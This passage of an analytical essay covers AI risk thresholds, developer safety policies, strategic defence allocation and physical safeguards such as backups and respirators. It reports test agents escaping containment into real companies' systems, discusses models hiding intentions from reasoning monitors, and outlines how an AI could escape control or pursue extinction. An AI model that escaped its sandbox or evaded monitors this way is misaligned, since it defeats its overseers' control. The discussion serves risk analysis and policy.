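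Somebody who wants proof of danger before paying for safeguards will notice that this interval includes 1, which means no effect. A planner who wants to rule the danger out will notice that it also includes 2.6. Suppose *n* people try to make a weapon, each would succeed with probability *p* without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by *r*. The expected number of extra successes is

*n × p × (r − 1)*.

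If 100 people try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding (both figures are invented), an *r* of 1.4 means 0.04 extra successes on average, and an *r* of 2.62 means 0.16. If one success would cause a trillion dollars of damage, the expected extra damage is $40 billion and $160 billion, respectively.

The safeguards imposed a fairly small burden by comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. On these figures the precaution was reasonable, even though the trial gives only weak evidence that the models of 2025 were dangerous in novices' hands. However, this conclusion depends mostly on the invented *p* and the trillion dollars. Similar assumptions could justify a safeguard against almost any capability that might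 contribute to a catastrophe, so the argument is much less convincing for burdensome measures.

A developer also could not have waited for the trial's result, which came nine months after Anthropic applied its safeguards and covers models from mid-2025. A capability that doubles every four months grows nearly fivefold in nine months.

### Test agents that reached real systems

RAND's classes describe people who might steal a model, but in 2026 some models were themselves the intruders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission. In each case, the developer had meant the test environment to contain the agents.

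The incidents exposed a gap in how developers applied their thresholds. To find out whether a model is dangerous at hacking, a developer has to let it try, so the containment must be strong enough for a dangerous model before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for a Critical model. The cautious rule would have to cover the test itself, with containment designed for the greatest capability the model might have.

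OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes what the company changed after the July incident. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them behind several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools, and requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. The monitoring announced in August adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

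Anthropic's July policy already aimed to log all critical development work and check the logs for troubling behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Late in the year the company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to its own figure, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. A large number could mean a thorough search, weak earlier security, or both.

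### Thresholds without numbers

Critics object that most thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so the developer decides whether it has crossed them. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, use a benchmark of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case with claims graded in terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

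Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and would like independent bodies to judge those arguments. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. This is a fair account of the science, but it makes the thresholds depend on independent judges, and for most decisions no such judge has any power.

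Precise numbers do not solve the problem if they measure the wrong thing. In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross one. As the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains, OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* points, then

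*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln pᵢ)*.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly for any text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at breaking into computers with no change in its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check the figures that OpenAI has published.

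Developers have also changed some thresholds as their models approached them. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research requires a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not just in researchers' productivity. In May, it revised its threshold for new weapons to match more closely the threat it was worried about. Both changes may be improvements, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold to improve it or because the change was convenient. It would help here too if developers followed GAO's advice to the NRC and set the criteria for changing a threshold before they face pressure to change it.

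### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment except where the company has a significant lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

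Anthropic argues in its defence that the risk to society depends on every developer. If the careful ones pause and the others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a personal essay, *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Anthropic employee adds that the company had always been able to revise its policy. The company had warned in the earlier version that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee acknowledges that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

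The argument about competition is serious, but accepting it weakens the link between capability and safeguards. Under Anthropic's old policy, a stronger model required stronger safeguards. Under the new one, the requirement to delay also depends on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic pauses, another company's model could still cause harm, but the pause does prevent the harm that Anthropic's own model would have caused.

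Both companies have since slowed down, though no rule forced them to. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the pause had hurt its competitive position and complained that it could not tell whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

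Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 8 per cent in 14 days and by 41 to 67 per cent in 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait gives the people monitoring the model time for a first look, but it is far shorter than the years that some of RAND's security measures may need.

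These pauses suggest that a developer may stop even without a binding commitment. But because the pauses were voluntary, nobody outside the companies could have predicted when they would come or how long they would last, so a hospital or a government could not have planned around them.

### Borrowed engineering terms

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism". By this they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives, which they say lowers the standard AI has to meet, particularly in military use. They also argue that societies should decide democratically how much risk to accept, and that technologists have taken over that decision.

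In industries such as offshore oil, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe for a particular use. In Britain, a regulator has to accept it before the operator may begin. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. Its arguments may be just as careful, but the company itself decides whether they are good enough, with oversight from its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

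"Defence in depth" is another. OpenAI relies on several layers, including sandboxes, monitoring and training the model to behave well, so that others can help if one fails. Suppose there are four layers and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss together with probability

*0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000*.

Now suppose that in one case in 100, a single cause defeats all four layers, much as the flood did at Fukushima. The chance of a miss is then slightly over 1 in 100, about a hundred times higher than before, and a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

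AI safeguards may share a weakness too. OpenAI's monitors work best when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that learned to hide its intentions could both pass behavioural tests and evade the monitors. RAND's security levels are stricter because they call for a specific number of independent layers. OpenAI is right to study how well its monitors can read a model and what affects this, but it has not shown that its layers fail independently.

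Developers can answer that nuclear engineers had decades of operating records and equipment that stayed the same from year to year, while an AI developer has a new model every few months. Failure rates that a nuclear regulator would accept would take a long time to collect, and a rough safety case is better than none in the meantime. That is a good reason to use the methods before the data are complete, but it does not justify the confidence that people place in these terms in other industries, where a regulator can refuse the licence.

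## Attackers who adapt and safeguards that depend little on their skill

Attackers respond to defences, unlike a river, which does not rise higher because a town's flood wall has a low point. An attacker may attack only because they have found a weak point, and may go elsewhere once the defender repairs it. A planner who has bounded an attacker's skill and budget therefore still has to work out where the attacker will use them, which depends on the defences.

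### Two routes and a third

Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes into a system. Success on the first would cause damage of 100, and success on the second 60. (All the figures are invented.) If the defender spends *s* on a route, an attack along it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *s*), so

*expected loss = damage / (1 + s)*.

The defender has a budget of 6. Spending it all on the first route cuts the expected loss there to about 14, but the attacker then takes the second route, where the loss is 60. Spending 4 on the first and 2 on the second leaves an expected loss of 20 on each. No other split does better against an attacker who can see the split, because moving money away from either route raises the expected loss on that route above 20.

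The best split would be different if the threat were random. If a storm threatened the first route nine times in ten, whatever the defender did, the best plan would be to spend about 5.4 on that route and 0.6 on the second, for an average loss of about 18. An attacker who saw that plan would take the second route and cause a loss of about 37. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows for a simple class of models that when the threat is random, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, but when the threat is a strategic attacker, the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

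Now suppose the planner left out a third route, worth 50. The attacker takes it, and the loss rises from 20 to 50. Ten times the budget would not help if the defender spent it all on the two listed routes. Had the planner known about the third, spending 3.3, 1.6 and 1.1 on the three routes would have held the loss on each to about 23.

Some spending protects every route at once. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) analyses how a government should divide its money between guarding particular sites and measures such as border defence or intelligence, which protect all sites if they succeed. In the example, suppose that spending *g* on a general measure divides the loss on every route by 1 + *g*/2, so that each pound is half as effective as a pound spent on one route. If the defender spends 3 on the general measure and splits the rest between the listed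 routes, the loss falls to about 13 on each listed route and 20 on the unlisted one. The gain depends on the unlisted route passing through the general measure, which nobody can check in advance.

Defenders can seldom hide where they have spent their money. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* points out that investments too large to hide from taxpayers are also visible to terrorists. Powell (2007) studies the resulting dilemma in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. Heavy spending makes a vulnerable site safer, but it may also reveal to the attacker which site the defender is worried about.

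### Estimating what an attacker will do

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up a method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Experts estimate three quantities for each kind of attack, and analysts multiply them:

*risk = P(attack) × P(success if attempted) × consequence*.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object that the first probability depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the assessment itself. Suppose the experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they will probably fail, and choose the third, which would make the ranking wrong.

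Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. An attacker who knows no more than the defender will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and choose A if it would not. The table extends the calculation to all three of their cases.

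| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (and prefers A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Compared with defending only B, defending both leads to at most 60,000 more deaths and may save 198,000 lives. A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn has good reason to split the money.

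Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of their examples, 46 per cent of A attacks have succeeded and only 11 per cent of B attacks, so the defender strengthens A. But elite attackers made nearly all the A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks. Elites succeed 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Strengthening A pushes both groups towards B, which works better for each of them. A hospital's record of AI-run intrusions could mix strong and weak attackers in the same way.

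Supporters of the method suggest that intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answer that this may be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts do not, and they recommend choosing defences that work well across all the attack probabilities consistent with the defender's information. They also suggest, less convincingly, that better-informed attackers may attack less. In their own example, full information cuts the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent but raises the chance of a successful one from 60 to 72 per cent.

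### Routes that nobody could have listed

The planner in the example could have found the third route by looking harder, but an AI system more capable than its designers might use a route they could not have found however hard they looked. *Strong uncontainability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to asking somebody from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They might suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even if they saw the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because they would not know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature.

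If an AI system understood the world much better than its designers, planning for a range of speeds, budgets and numbers of agents would not bound what it could do, because the ability that mattered would not be among those parameters. This is the strongest objection to planning for a range of capabilities, and widening the range does not answer it.

The objection also applies to some weaker systems. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI system may search a part of the possibilities that people handle badly, and so surprise them even if it is less competent overall. SIKE was broken using a 25-year-old theorem, which shows that experts can overlook an attack even when all the knowledge it requires has been published.

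The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. *Strong uncontainability* concedes that no intelligence could win at noughts and crosses against sound play, and that chemists know enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. A planner can therefore rely more on a list of ways to get past a simple machine than on a list of ways to talk a member of staff into opening a door.

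### Bounds on physical action

An AI system that has thought of an unforeseen plan still needs energy, materials, time and access to carry it out. A planner can set ranges for these without guessing the plan. If each unit of harm takes at least *m* of some material, *e* of energy and *t* of machine time, and the attacker can get *M*, *E* and *T*, then

*units of harm ≤ the smallest of M/m, E/e and T/t*.

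Skill can reduce *m*, *e* and *t*, but not below what physics allows. These physical limits give an upper bound on what future technology can do, whereas exploratory engineering gives a lower bound. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes an essay in which Amodei makes the related point that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and that very intelligent AI will likewise run short of things other than intelligence.

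In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND used such quantities to study whether AI could kill everybody. They found that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but that a few hundred million tonnes of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but it is a lot to make in secret. A hidden industry producing 5 million tonnes a year (an invented figure) would need 60 years to make 300 million. Inspectors could look for factories on that scale without knowing the AI system's intentions.

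Pathogens are the exception, because they multiply and an attacker needs very little to start with. A single disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. They concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and then keep operating without people.

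Each of these limits can loosen. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system would not need to hurry once people had lost control of it, since it could then have billions of years. The need for sixty years of chemical production protects people only while they can still shut the factories. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler expects advanced AI to dramatically relax the limits on energy and materials. A RAND paper examines how the convergence of robotics and frontier AI adds to national security risks. Capable robots would give an AI system the physical access that it now needs people for.

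Limits on computation are too remote to help with planning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could multiply effective compute by about 10¹³. The stocks, factories and machines that an attacker could obtain in the next few years set more useful limits, but somebody has to keep counting them. These limits also do little to prevent harms such as the theft of hospital records, because copying information takes almost no energy and no materials.

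### How fast a safeguard weakens

Safeguards that are equally good today may not remain so. Suppose a safeguard now fails against a share *f* of attacks, and attackers' skill grows by a factor of *g*. A simple model of the new failure rate, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, is

*f × gᵏ*,

where *k* measures how sensitive the safeguard is to skill. Take an email filter that misses one malicious message in 1,000, with a *k* of 2, and offline backups that fail one time in ten for dull reasons such as faulty tapes, with a *k* of zero. (These figures are invented.) If skill doubles every four months, the filter's failure rate reaches 6.4 per cent after a year, and it passes the backups' 10 per cent about a month later. Within two years the filter stops nothing, while the backups are as good as they were.

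A hospital that needs 18 months to install the backups would have to order them while the filter still looked a hundred times more reliable. Nobody has measured *k* for most real safeguards, but a planner can often tell whether it is near zero by asking whether an attacker would have to change a physical fact to get past the safeguard, or only the contents of a message.

### Formally verified software

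In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want the infrastructure around advanced AI to run on software proven to meet its specification, starting with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even if an untrusted AI system wrote it.

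The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). In a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional hackers were given control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer but could not break through seL4 into the rest. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. At that rate, proving a million-line records system correct would take more than 2,000 person-years.

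Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to lower that cost. They cite an AI system that proved 56.5 per cent of a standard collection of theorems in 2020, and another that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Those were mathematical theorems, so somebody had already stated exactly what to prove. For software, people still have to write the specification, and if it is wrong, the safeguard fails completely. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder using a nurse's stolen password would meet that specification. They also repeat the story that the launch code for American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years, and even a perfectly verified lock would have opened for anyone who entered that code.

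*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a further objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that proofs describe mathematical computers, while real ones obey physical laws that scientists may yet revise. New physics is a remote worry, but processors have already behaved in unexpected ways. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in how processors work ahead to save time, which allowed programs to read memory that should have been closed to them. A proof that assumes the processor keeps such memory private cannot rule out this kind of leak.

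### Respirators and clean air

A respirator catches particles by their size and movement, so a new virus is no harder to filter for being new. An N95 mask has to stop at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, though leaks around the edge matter more in use. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask reduces what the wearer breathes in by a factor of 10, and a full-face mask by a factor of 50.

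If *d* is the dose a person would breathe in unprotected, scaled so that a dose of 1 infects 63 per cent of people, and *F* is the protection factor, a common model puts the chance of infection at

*1 − exp(−d / F)*.

| Unprotected dose | No respirator | Half-mask (*F* = 10) | Full-face (*F* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 63% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

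A skilled attacker can still weaken this safeguard by designing a pathogen that infects people at lower doses, which moves everybody down the table. Cleaner air counteracts this without anyone having to wear anything. Raising a room's clean airflow from two to 12 air changes an hour cuts the long-run dose from shared air to about a sixth, though it helps less when two people are talking face to face.

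Reusable half-masks for 10 million essential workers would cost £300 million at an assumed £30 each, and refitting buildings would cost far more. Some of that money would be well spent even if no attack came, because clean air protects against new diseases as well as bioterrorism. Powell analyses this pair as an example of a threat that is partly strategic and partly natural.

The evidence that respirator filters work is much better than the evidence that they protect people in practice. In a large randomised trial in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and cut symptomatic infections by only about 9 per cent. However, the trial used cloth and surgical masks, and most people still didn't wear one. Respirators also help only if the disease travels through the air and somebody notices it in time for people to put them on. An attacker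 who knew that a country had stockpiled respirators might choose a disease that spreads by insects, or one that causes no symptoms for weeks.

### Control of physical materials

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no access to secrets to design a nuclear bomb, and experts judged that their design would probably have worked. Sixty years later, no terrorist group is known to have built one. Getting the material has been a much bigger obstacle than designing the bomb, and even a skilled designer can't do without it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a weapon, though a better designer can manage with less.

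The IAEA spends about €150 million a year checking that countries have not diverted such material, and the countries pay for their own guards. The safeguard depends on the authorities knowing about every source. A secret enrichment plant would defeat it, and so would an insider who removed a little at a time, within the accounts' margin of error.

Controls on biological materials depend more on the attacker's skill than controls on uranium do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, among the measures that could protect society against AI-enabled biological risks. But recognising what a sequence does is harder than weighing uranium. An attacker might disguise a sequence, split it between several suppliers, or buy a synthesis machine and make the DNA in private. Tegmark and Omohundro propose machines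 that run only when given a proof that the product is safe, but specifying what "safe" means for a molecule would be difficult.

### Offline backups

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) treats breaches as inevitable and aims for continuity and recovery. Offline backups are the simplest way to pursue this. When the NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped the servers that held the company's directory of users and machines. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, where even better malware could not have reached it. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, but it rebuilt its network from that copy in about ten days.

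For a hospital, the main drawback may be slow recovery. Suppose its records fill 50 terabytes, its backups can be read at one gigabyte a second, and its wards can manage without the records for four hours. A full restoration would take about 14 hours, but a separate offline copy of the most urgent tenth could be restored in less than an hour and a half. Real recoveries are slower, because staff first have to remove the intruder from the systems. After ransomware locked the Irish health service's systems in May 2021, the criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, but full recovery still took about four months.

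Several ordinary failures would defeat the backups: a copy that already contains the intruder's software, a drive left plugged in, or a restore process that nobody had tested.

### Adapting society to AI

Researchers have also applied this reasoning to whole societies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability of a society's systems to withstand the shocks and harms that AI brings, recover from them and adapt afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that open-weight models make resilience more urgent, because even strong safeguards at the source will not stop every misuse. It also argues that there is little time to prepare deliberately while the threats are still fairly limited, and that this preparation should reinforce AI governance rather than replace it.

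Jackson reaches a similar view by considering accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems with complex interactions and little slack for correcting errors. Jackson expects AI agents to add complexity and speed to systems that already fit this description. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said it had mature governance for autonomous agents. His argument does not depend on estimates of attackers' future skill, since many of the incidents he has in mind involve no attacker.

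There is little evidence that such measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI, but a society can score well on resources and institutions and still respond badly. The framework also identifies a tension between preserving a system as it was and changing it. A hospital that can go back to paper records for a week has preserved its old way of working. Using AI to find and repair flaws in its systems would be a form of adaptation, and would depend much more on keeping up with attackers.

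Incentives may matter as much as technique. Brown and Cox observed that American law partly covered infrastructure owners for losses from terrorism, which gave them less reason to make their infrastructure resilient and may have left attackers more attractive targets. A government that promised to compensate hospitals for AI-run attacks would have the same problem. To qualify for payment, hospitals could be required to run a drill in which they disconnect their records system, restore it from the offline copy and report how long the wards went without it.
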